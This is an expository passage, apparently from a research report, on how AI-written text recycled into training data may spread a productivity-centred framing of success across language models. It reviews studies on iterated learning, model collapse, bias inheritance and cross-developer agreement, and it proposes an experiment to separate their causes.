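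Taori and Hashimoto also tested sentence completion with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which wrote 80% of each round's new text. When it sampled words roughly in proportion to their probability, the average number of quotation marks in its completions rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

Chatbots usually sample their words, but preference optimisation can also create a push. In the earlier example of reward training, the push was 24 points towards the answer about weekly targets. If each developer trains each new assistant with a reward model that has the same slant, the push *b* recurs in every generation, even though no assistant exaggerates the text it copies.

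### Learners who share assumptions

Psychologists studied a similar loop, called iterated learning, long before chatbots. Each learner sees data that the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about it and produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed this process for learners who use Bayes' rule to combine the data with a prior, which represents how readily they would adopt each hypothesis before seeing any data. If learners pick hypotheses at random in proportion to the resulting probabilities, the chain ends up reflecting the prior, whatever the first learner saw, because the prior acts on every learner and the first data affect the chain only once.

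Their example with two languages works equally well with two frames. Suppose a learner who sees advice about goals adopts the frame about friends 10% of the time, and a learner who sees advice about friends adopts the frame about goals 30% of the time. In the long run, the share of learners who use the frame about goals is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1} = 75\%$$

This is true even if the chain began with nothing but advice about friends.

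A prior pulls a model towards a fixed level, whereas *b* in the formula adds a constant amount. The table compares the two, again with human advice at 30%. In the last column, each model closes 40% of the gap between its training text and a prior of 80%. For a model trained only on human text, that shift is also 20 points.

| AI share of training text | Answers with a constant push | Answers with a pull towards 80% |
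|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 52% | 51% |
| 25% | 57% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 59% |
| 75% | Impossible (110%) | 66% |
| 100% | No limit | 80% |

The two versions give similar results when humans write most of the text, but diverge when models do. In the second case, the pull towards a prior seems more realistic because it never produces a share above 100%.

It is unclear what prior a language model would have about success. Random starting weights presumably encode nothing about careers, so if a developer pretrains a model from scratch, any pull towards a particular view of success has to come from the training text or from later stages such as preference optimisation. A student model fine-tuned from an existing base model starts with whatever that model has learned, which could act as a prior.

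Researchers can try to measure such priors without retraining a model. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a way to run iterated learning through prompts, but warns that networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners and that chains of them can degenerate. The proof by Griffiths and Kalish also assumes that learners choose hypotheses randomly, and the outcome is more complicated if they always choose the most probable one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) therefore tries to distinguish random from deterministic decisions in language models, testing them on estimating proportions. Researchers could adapt the iterated method to study priors about success by showing a model one piece of advice about a good year, asking for another, giving that to a fresh copy, and repeating this many times.

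Copied habits may also fade more slowly than the basic theory suggests. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain of learners can preserve its original language indefinitely if each one trains on slightly more data than the last. Training sets for language models have grown greatly, so an early assistant's habits might last longer in a chain of models that learn only from one another.

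### Model collapse and the human text that prevents it

The best-known danger of repeated training is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When models train on text from earlier models, rare kinds of text disappear and the output becomes less varied. This can happen by chance alone. If one answer in a thousand describes a good year as one spent in prayer, a random sample of a thousand will include none about 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample cannot learn the idea from it, and later models cannot learn it either unless it comes from another source.

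Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, examined which patterns disappear first when models are repeatedly trained on model-written text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 50,000 passages of human text and had it write 50,000 new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the new passages and continued this process for ten generations. They did the same with Mistral 7B. By the end, the rarest quarter of sentence patterns in Llama's text kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones.

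If frames behave like sentence patterns, the same process would make productivity framing rarer in a collection of text where most advice about a good year is about family.

Some changes also reversed direction. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. An experiment that ended after the third generation would have shown a rise instead of the eventual fall, so short experiments on frames may be misleading.

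Filtering helped only when it selected for quality. In one version, a larger Llama model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it was consistent and whether it survived summarising. Keeping the top 70% held the structure score at 0.48 in the tenth generation, while keeping a random 70% did no better than no filter. Text scores well on those tests if it communicates clearly, and advice can do that in any frame. Such a filter could therefore keep the language of a corpus from degrading while leaving a slant in place.

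In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse if developers keep the human data and add synthetic text to it. Their result fits the formula, in which human writing stops the framed share from growing forever. But Guo and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and others that reports strong collapse from small fractions of synthetic text, so the question isn't settled.

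Even if human data prevents collapse, it doesn't remove a repeated slant. In the invented example, people write 75% of the training text in every round, yet the models end up using the frame almost twice as often as people do. The models could be fluent, accurate and varied in most respects, so they might pass a test for collapse.

### Retelling without retraining

Text can drift even when nobody trains a new model. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a human text, passed its output to a fresh copy and repeated this for 50 steps. They ran the chains with six models and 20 starting texts, asking the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

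For each property of a text, such as its length or how positive it was, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted the final value from the starting value:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain would bring texts ever closer to *I*/(1 − *s*), wherever they started. Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor. The resting point of the training loop has the same form, with *s* = *a* and *I* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *ab*.

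Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A model has a lot of freedom when it gives advice about a good year, so that advice may be more prone to drift than a paraphrase.

The result of a single step often did not predict the result after many. For example, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Perez and colleagues did not measure frames, but a researcher could use their method on the invented page about a year spent caring for a father, and record at which step, if any, the year becomes a lesson in time management.

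### When people's own writing changes

The formula assumes that people keep writing as they did before. If they adopt some of a chatbot's framing, even text they write without help can carry it into the next model. Suppose people take a fifth of their framing from chatbots and the rest from their older habits. With an AI share of 25%, chatbots now supply the framing for 40% of the training text, directly or through people, because

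$$1 - (0.75 \times 0.80) = 0.40$$

With the same 20-point push, answers would settle at about 63% instead of 57%. A detector that counted AI-written pages would miss this part of the loop.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such feedback can fix a belief in place. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown number. The system learns from the users' beliefs, the users learn from the system, and neither allows for the fact that some of the evidence is their own, coming back to them. Everyone becomes confident in a false value if

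$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

*N* − 1 is the number of users, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is the weight the system gives each user's belief, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> is the weight each user gives the system's. A weight of 1 means another's belief counts as much as one's own. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.1.

Adding users may not make this condition easier to meet, because a system with more users will probably give each of them less weight. If it averages their beliefs, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes *λ*<sub>2</sub> > 1, which means users would have to trust the system more than themselves. The model also concerns a question with a true answer, and the question of what makes a life successful may not have one. A population could still lose alternative views of success without anyone holding a false belief.

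Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 nano. The agents began with opinions from Reddit on four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had summarised their opinions. Their opinions always converged near one extreme. Since GPT-4.1 nano played both the agents and the authority, the result may reflect its tendencies more than those of people.

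Their evidence from real users is mixed. In WildChat, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when the site switched to new versions of the models, which fits the hypothesis. But a new version can change users' messages for many reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show that the version had learned from earlier users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and none of the measures concerned success.

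### Experiments with biased generated text

The most direct experiments on *a*, the share of generated text, come from research on social bias. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biased training examples, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of those and real data, with a generated share of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They tested the resulting models on ten tasks about gender and culture.

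Some of the generated text was biased because its prompts invited comparison. One kind of prompt described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". Another asked for a biography of someone such as a professor, without mentioning gender.

At every share of generated text in the training data, the fine-tuned Llama became better at recognising men's professions from their biographies and worse at recognising women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but usually more for men. The frequency of each group in the training text did not explain this, since Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineer, when the prompt left gender open. Counting the synthetic documents with productivity framing might likewise be a poor way to predict how a model trained on them gives advice.

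Li and colleagues then repeated the training over several rounds, each time adding equal amounts of new real data and generated text. The recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, so the gap widened. Accuracy eventually fell for both groups. This supports the idea that a bias can grow even when each round includes new human data, although the formula predicts that the growth should slow.

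The bias did not always grow, and in two models it went the other way:

| Test | Effect of adding biased generated text |
|---|---|
| Llama, tasks less related to bias, such as spam detection | Performance generally improved at shares of 10% and 20% |
| Llama, stories about characters with Spanish names | Fewer negative adjectives |
| Four Qwen3 models | Salaries rose more for men, and the models chose fewer women for jobs |
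| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Salaries rose more for women, and the model chose more women |
| GPT-4o mini, with half of 89,600 biographies generated | Salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose fewer men |

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier training for fairness made GPT-4o mini favour women and that the new data strengthened this tendency. If so, the sign of *b* depends on the model as well as the text, and the same synthetic advice could push one assistant towards achievement and another towards relationships.

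These tasks involve pay and hiring, but they test which people a model favours, not whether it treats a career as the measure of a good life. The story task is closer to the subject because it counts adjectives related to agency and communion, but the main results combine negative adjectives from both groups with others about beliefs, so they don't show a shift between agency and communion.

The researchers tried three remedies. One placed a warning before each generated example, saying that it might contain bias. Another replaced revealing words, such as "Arabic", with a blank. The third added a penalty to the training loss:

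$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{P_o}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

Here *φ*(*x*, *y*) is the model's numerical representation of a question and its answer. The penalty grows with the difference between the average *φ* over the original data, *P<sub>o</sub>*, and the average over the generated data, *P<sub>a</sub>*.

None of the remedies worked in every case. The warning helped most with simple classification, and the blanks helped most when only 5% of the data was generated. The penalty did best on the hiring and salary tasks, but it worked less well against some kinds of bias when half of the data was generated.

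Since no search term reliably finds productivity framing, blanking out words would probably do little against it. A warning would be easy to add, but the model would have to recognise the frame to discount it. The penalty needs no list of words, but it does need a collection of human advice to compare with. If that collection came from the "Success" shelf, the penalty could teach the model the frame it was supposed to remove.

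### Different genres, old text and several developers

The value of *a* depends on the subject. Models appear to write a larger share of new self-help books than of web pages in general, so a single figure for the whole web could understate how strong the loop is for advice about success. Instruction data copied from another model is a more extreme case, since that model may have written nearly all the answers. If each developer also applies preference training with the same slant, the slant can grow from teacher to student with hardly any human text to limit it.

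Old human writing also stays in corpora. If a corpus keeps all its old text and a quarter of each new batch is AI-written, the resting point is the same as before, but the corpus approaches it more slowly. Each time the corpus doubles in size, it closes about 40% of the remaining gap. A developer who trains mostly on recent pages would reach that point sooner.

Developers can change *b* much faster than the web changes. If a developer removed the push after the loop had settled at 57%, the next model would use the frame in about 37% of its answers, and the one after that in 32%. The push could also be negative. Reward models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher than those built on Llama did, so developers' pushes may well differ in size or even in direction.

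The loop may therefore make productivity framing more common without making different companies' models more alike. Suppose developer A's models have a push of 30 points and developer B's a push of 10, and each writes half of the AI text that both later train on. With human advice at 30% and an AI share of 25%, A's answers settle at 67% and B's at 47%. Without any AI text, they would settle at 60% and 40%, so the AI text raises both by 7 points and leaves the gap between them at 20.

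## How far models from different developers agree

If one view of success has spread between companies' models, those models should now frame questions about success in similar ways, though such agreement could also have other causes. Researchers have measured agreement on metaphors, slogans, single words and value surveys, but none seem to have compared how different companies' models frame a question like the one about a successful year.

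### Similar answers to open questions

The best-known evidence of agreement comes from *Artificial Hivemind*. For *Artificial Hivemind*, the researchers took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers' embeddings, the same kind of number lists as in the earlier study of self-care advice, with the same cosine measure. For models A and B, the average similarity on one request is

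$$\bar{s}_{AB} = \frac{1}{50 \times 50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\cos(a_i, b_j)$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are the embeddings of the two models' answers. Across all the requests, the averages for pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the answers match. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a length and tone, and all of these raise the score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much, using answers from 43 of the original study's models:

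| Pair of answers | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 |

A metaphor about time as a river and one about time as a thief would belong in the bottom row. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* scored 0.71, so their answers may be no more alike than answers with different ideas, though the two studies used different requests and models. The answer about weekly targets and the answer about friends might also score around 0.7, so a high score is weak evidence that two models share a frame.

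Some of the effect remains despite this criticism. Only 20–32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the original study's pairs. But that 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so it is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that models from different companies agree.

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus gave exactly the same reply when asked for a motto for a social media page on "successes, wealth, and self-help": "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models are Alibaba's, so the match is no evidence of a frame spreading between developers. The user had also named all three themes. Models from different companies sometimes matched too, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Human advertisers often use phrases like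 this, so the two models could have learned it separately.

*Artificial Hivemind* mentions synthetic data only as a possible cause of such similarities, alongside shared data pipelines, and leaves the question to later research.

### Compared with people

Agreement between models means more if people agree less than the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

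For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a tree". He counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. For 20 of the categories, he compared the models' answers with existing records of the first answers American students gave about two decades ago. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

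The models agreed much less about virtues. Honesty, their most common answer, made up only 23% of the total, one of the lowest figures in the study. Agreement about trees may therefore not extend to views of a good life.

If copying between models accumulated over time, newer models should also agree with each other more than older ones did. Parikh found this in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but several of the newest Claude models gave the common answers less often. Across the six largest developers, the trend was no longer clear when he compared only models of a similar class.

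The Community Alignment study, which Meta researchers describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tests something closer to advice. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and others in whether they emphasised economic and physical security or self-expression. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which values the models' answers expressed.

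In English, the models' scores were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. This leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

The difference in variety is probably smaller than it looks. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, while each model's score averaged all the relevant ones, and averages over fewer requests vary more by chance. People also chose from answers the researchers had selected to be different, whereas the models wrote their own. If people had written answers too, many might have been as balanced as the models'.

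Neither scale measures productivity framing. Self-expression means an emphasis on individual autonomy, so both "choose goals that matter to you" and "keep your evenings for whatever you love" could count as self-expressive. The study suggests that models share a leaning towards individual choice, but a model with that leaning could give either answer about a good year.

It also shows that the models agree by default but can give other answers when asked. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases. When they asked for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. If productivity framing works the same way, a model might use it in most answers and still be able to write the answer about friends.

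### Work and leisure in cultural surveys

Surveys of national culture ask more directly about work. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. It covers job security, relations with bosses and the importance of keeping time free for fun, among other things. The answers produce scores on six dimensions, and the distance between a model and a country is

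$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \lvert m_k - c_k \rvert$$

where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the model's score on dimension *k* and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the country's. A smaller distance means more similar scores. Luther and Brown compared the models with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States:

| Model | Closest country | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
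| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| Mistral Large | None within 120 | – |

The two DeepSeek models gave answers further from China's than any other model, although a Chinese company made them. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found that both models' answers stayed closer to those of the United States even when the questions were in Chinese and the instructions told the models to answer as Chinese people. GPT-4.1, an American model, gave answers close to China's when the questions were in Chinese.

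These results could mean that DeepSeek's models picked up American attitudes from American assistants, though probably not from GPT-4. Many developers trained on GPT-4's answers or ratings, but it was reasonably close to every country in the first survey except the United States. DeepSeek's models could have got their American scores from a later model such as GPT-4o, which was close to the United States in the second study, or from English-language text written by people.

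The totals are also a poor measure of views on leisure, because two models could be equally far from the United States while giving opposite answers about free time. The separate answers about free time and job security would be more useful. In the second study, Luther and Brown also changed the questions to ask about "the average person", so a model might have described a typical American without sharing that person's priorities.

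### Where models disagree

The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, someone about to address their company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

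Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The measure of disagreement was

$$D = \max(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

where *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the twelve scores for each value. If six models scored 6 on a value and the other six scored 3, its standard deviation would be 1.5, which the researchers counted as high disagreement.

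Most of the models diverged widely in over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios. That rate doesn't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers built the scenarios to force a conflict between values and rewrote many of them so that the user already favoured one side. A question about how to have a good year rarely forces a model to choose between two values, and most answers could include both goals and friends.

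The developers' models also differed in character. OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and Claude models ethical responsibility. The paper's summary groups xAI's Grok with OpenAI's models on efficiency, but its detailed results group Grok with Gemini on emotional depth. Efficiency is part of productivity framing, so these differences are some evidence that the framing is stronger in some companies' models than in others.

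But the method could not have found a frame that all twelve models share. To identify each model's values, the researchers asked Claude 4 Opus what that model expressed distinctively compared with the others. If every model had treated a question about retirement as a planning problem, planning wouldn't have been distinctive of any of them.

Two of the most relevant categories, "business effectiveness" and "personal growth and wellbeing", showed no clear split between companies, though some individual models still expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suspect that developers think less about such values when they train a model's character. If so, how a model treats work and self-improvement may depend more on its training data than on deliberate decisions by its developer.

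More recent comparisons also find that achievement isn't a shared priority. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They compared each model's answers to a questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values with its answers to concrete dilemmas. All ten models gave benevolence a higher relative priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, but the relative priority of achievement rose in five models and fell in the other five.

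These figures measure change, so they don't show how highly any model ranked achievement in the end. The dilemmas set achievement only against concern for other people, not leisure. When the researchers added high stakes and a deadline, the models tended to prioritise pleasure less and security and goals more. A user who describes having a good year as an urgent problem might therefore get a more goal-centred answer.

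In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) compared achievement with all nine other values. Eight mostly small or inexpensive models invented dilemmas in fields such as medicine, business and counselling, then chose between two values in each. None had achievement among its top three, while seven ranked benevolence third. Pleasure came last for six models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also ranked it below achievement. Professional dilemmas seldom offer a good reason to choose pleasure, so its low ranking doesn't show that the models would recommend an evening off only as a way to get more done.

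### Developers' principles as a counterforce

A developer can change a frame that its model has inherited, even without knowing where the frame came from. Many developers train their models using documents that describe how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. In a method called constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft according to a written principle and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. Next, an AI judge uses the principles to compare further answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones the judge rates higher.

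Suppose a principle said, "Do not assume that the user wants to be more productive." A model that had learned to open with weekly targets might revise its draft to ask what made past years feel worthwhile. If the answer about targets had a 60% probability at first and the judge scored the answer about friends one point higher, training under the earlier reward formula, with *β* = 1, would lower the probability of the answer about targets to 36%, so one round of training could outweigh a moderate inherited leaning.

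This would work only if the principles covered the subject, and general principles may not. The answer about targets and the answer about friends are both honest, harmless and helpful. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found many scenarios in which OpenAI's models gave very different answers that all complied with the Model Spec. In one scenario, every model rightly refused to explain how to make a gun at home, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe.

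The judge also has to interpret the principles. When three AI models assessed whether answers complied with the Model Spec, each pair agreed in only 68–77% of cases. A judge that rates answers without steps as unhelpful could bring back productivity framing even if the principle it applies doesn't mention such framing.

There is some evidence that later training can lead models with the same origins to give different answers. According to Parikh, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. V3-0324 mostly gave the same answers as other companies' models, while V3.2 was among the least conventional in the study. The gap narrowed when he set the models to give their most likely answer, so a large part of the change was in how widely V3.2 varied its answers.

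The differences between companies' models in the stress test are weaker evidence for the effect of written principles. They may come from the principles, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues note that they could also come from pretraining data or other data used in later training. A fairer test would compare one model before and after character training, using questions about success.

### Four explanations for agreement

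Where models do agree, the agreement could have at least four causes: shared human text, similar raters, similar commercial aims and copied outputs. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments, lists several overlapping possible causes, including shared web data and similar training and alignment methods.

Shared human text is the best-supported explanation so far for why models agree. Fortier and colleagues gave base models from three developers the words "Sure! Happy to help" before asking for a metaphor. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 each described doubt most often as a shadow and language most often as a bridge, though they differed on nostalgia. Parikh found that four base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. However, all these models are recent enough to have learned from chatbot text as well as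 human writing.

In Parikh's study, the winning answer was the most common word in ordinary writing for only 14 of the 96 categories, so models don't simply repeat the most frequent word. This is another reason to doubt that counts of productivity framing in training text would predict a model's answers.

Models could become more alike if companies hire similar raters, give them similar instructions or use the same AI judges. The differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma suggest that this effect isn't uniform. Hiring more varied raters might not be enough to reduce it. The Community Alignment paper found that standard training methods struggled to learn traditional values from existing preference data because the answers raters chose between hardly varied, much like the earlier pair about work-life balance.

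Commercial aims are harder to isolate because they affect models through a developer's other choices. A company that sells an assistant to offices has reason to collect examples of office work, reward answers that people can act on and write principles about efficiency. Two companies could do this independently and end up with similar models. None of the studies in this section tests that possibility.

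The disputes of 2026 show that companies train on one another's outputs, but there is little direct evidence that this causes models to agree. The most suggestive case is the word "serendipity", which made up 46% of answers when Parikh asked models to "Pick a word". The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found that the fine-tuning data included examples of a simulated tool that returns random words, with results written by a model. The tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. This looks like one model's tendency passing to another, but it is only a correlation. The share fell to 2% by the end of training, so later stages can weaken such a tendency.

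The four causes make different predictions about how often a model will use productivity framing:

| Main cause | Base models from before ChatGPT | Assistants trained only on human text | Students with known teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human text | About as often as today's assistants | About as often as other assistants | Similar rates whoever the teacher is |
| Similar raters | Less often than today's assistants | As often as others, but only after preference training | Similar rates after the same ratings |
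| Similar commercial aims | Less often than today's assistants | As often as others built for the same customers | Similar rates if built for the same customers |
| Copied outputs | Less often than today's assistants | Less often than other assistants | Each student closer to its own teacher |

Several of these causes probably act on real models at once, which would make the predictions harder to tell apart. An old base model also needs a prompt that makes it give advice, and that prompt can affect the framing, so researchers would have to use the same prompt with newer base models.

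OpenAI's models from 2022 would help to distinguish the influence of human raters from that of copying other assistants, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human examples and ratings before there were popular chatbots to copy. If InstructGPT's advice had productivity framing much more often than GPT-3's did, copying from other assistants could not be the reason. Even if nobody can run the old models any more, researchers could examine surviving answers, such as the advice text-davinci-003 wrote for Alpaca's training data.

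### An experiment to separate them

A controlled experiment would vary each cause while holding the others fixed. It could have four stages:

1. Researchers pretrain two base models on different samples of web pages from before November 2022, to stand in for two developers. They pretrain two more on recent pages, which include AI-written text.
2. They fine-tune copies of each base model on answers to the same requests. One set of answers comes from people, one from an assistant that often uses productivity framing and one from an assistant that rarely does.
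3. They train each copy further with human ratings. Half the copies get ratings from people who were told to choose what would help a busy professional most, and half from people who were told to choose the answer they would be gladdest to receive.
4. They ask every model open questions about success, and coders who don't know which model wrote an answer record its main frame.

This would produce 24 finished models from only four pretraining runs. The researchers should also test the models after each stage, because preference training could hide an effect of the teacher. They should randomly assign raters to the two instructions, so that differences in the raters' backgrounds aren't mistaken for effects of the instructions.

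If human text is the main cause of productivity framing, the models pretrained on old pages should already use it often, and changing the teacher or the instructions should make little difference. If copying between models matters most, students of the two assistants should differ clearly, even when they share a base model and raters. A large difference between the effects of the two sets of instructions would point to commercial aims. If both sets of ratings increased the framing by a similar amount, the raters' shared tastes would be a more likely explanation, which could be tested with a second group of raters from another country.

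The researchers would also need a sensible measure of agreement. Suppose two models each use productivity framing in 60% of their answers. If one picks an answer from each at random, the two will match on whether they have the frame only 52% of the time, because

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

The models would look quite different by that measure even though they use the frame equally often. Comparing the rates directly avoids this problem and would also show whether a change brought the two stand-in developers' rates closer together or raised both by the same amount.

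The test suggested earlier would be a version that needs fewer resources. In it, copies of one base model learn from two teachers' answers to the same requests, but it couldn't rule out an effect of AI-written text in pretraining.
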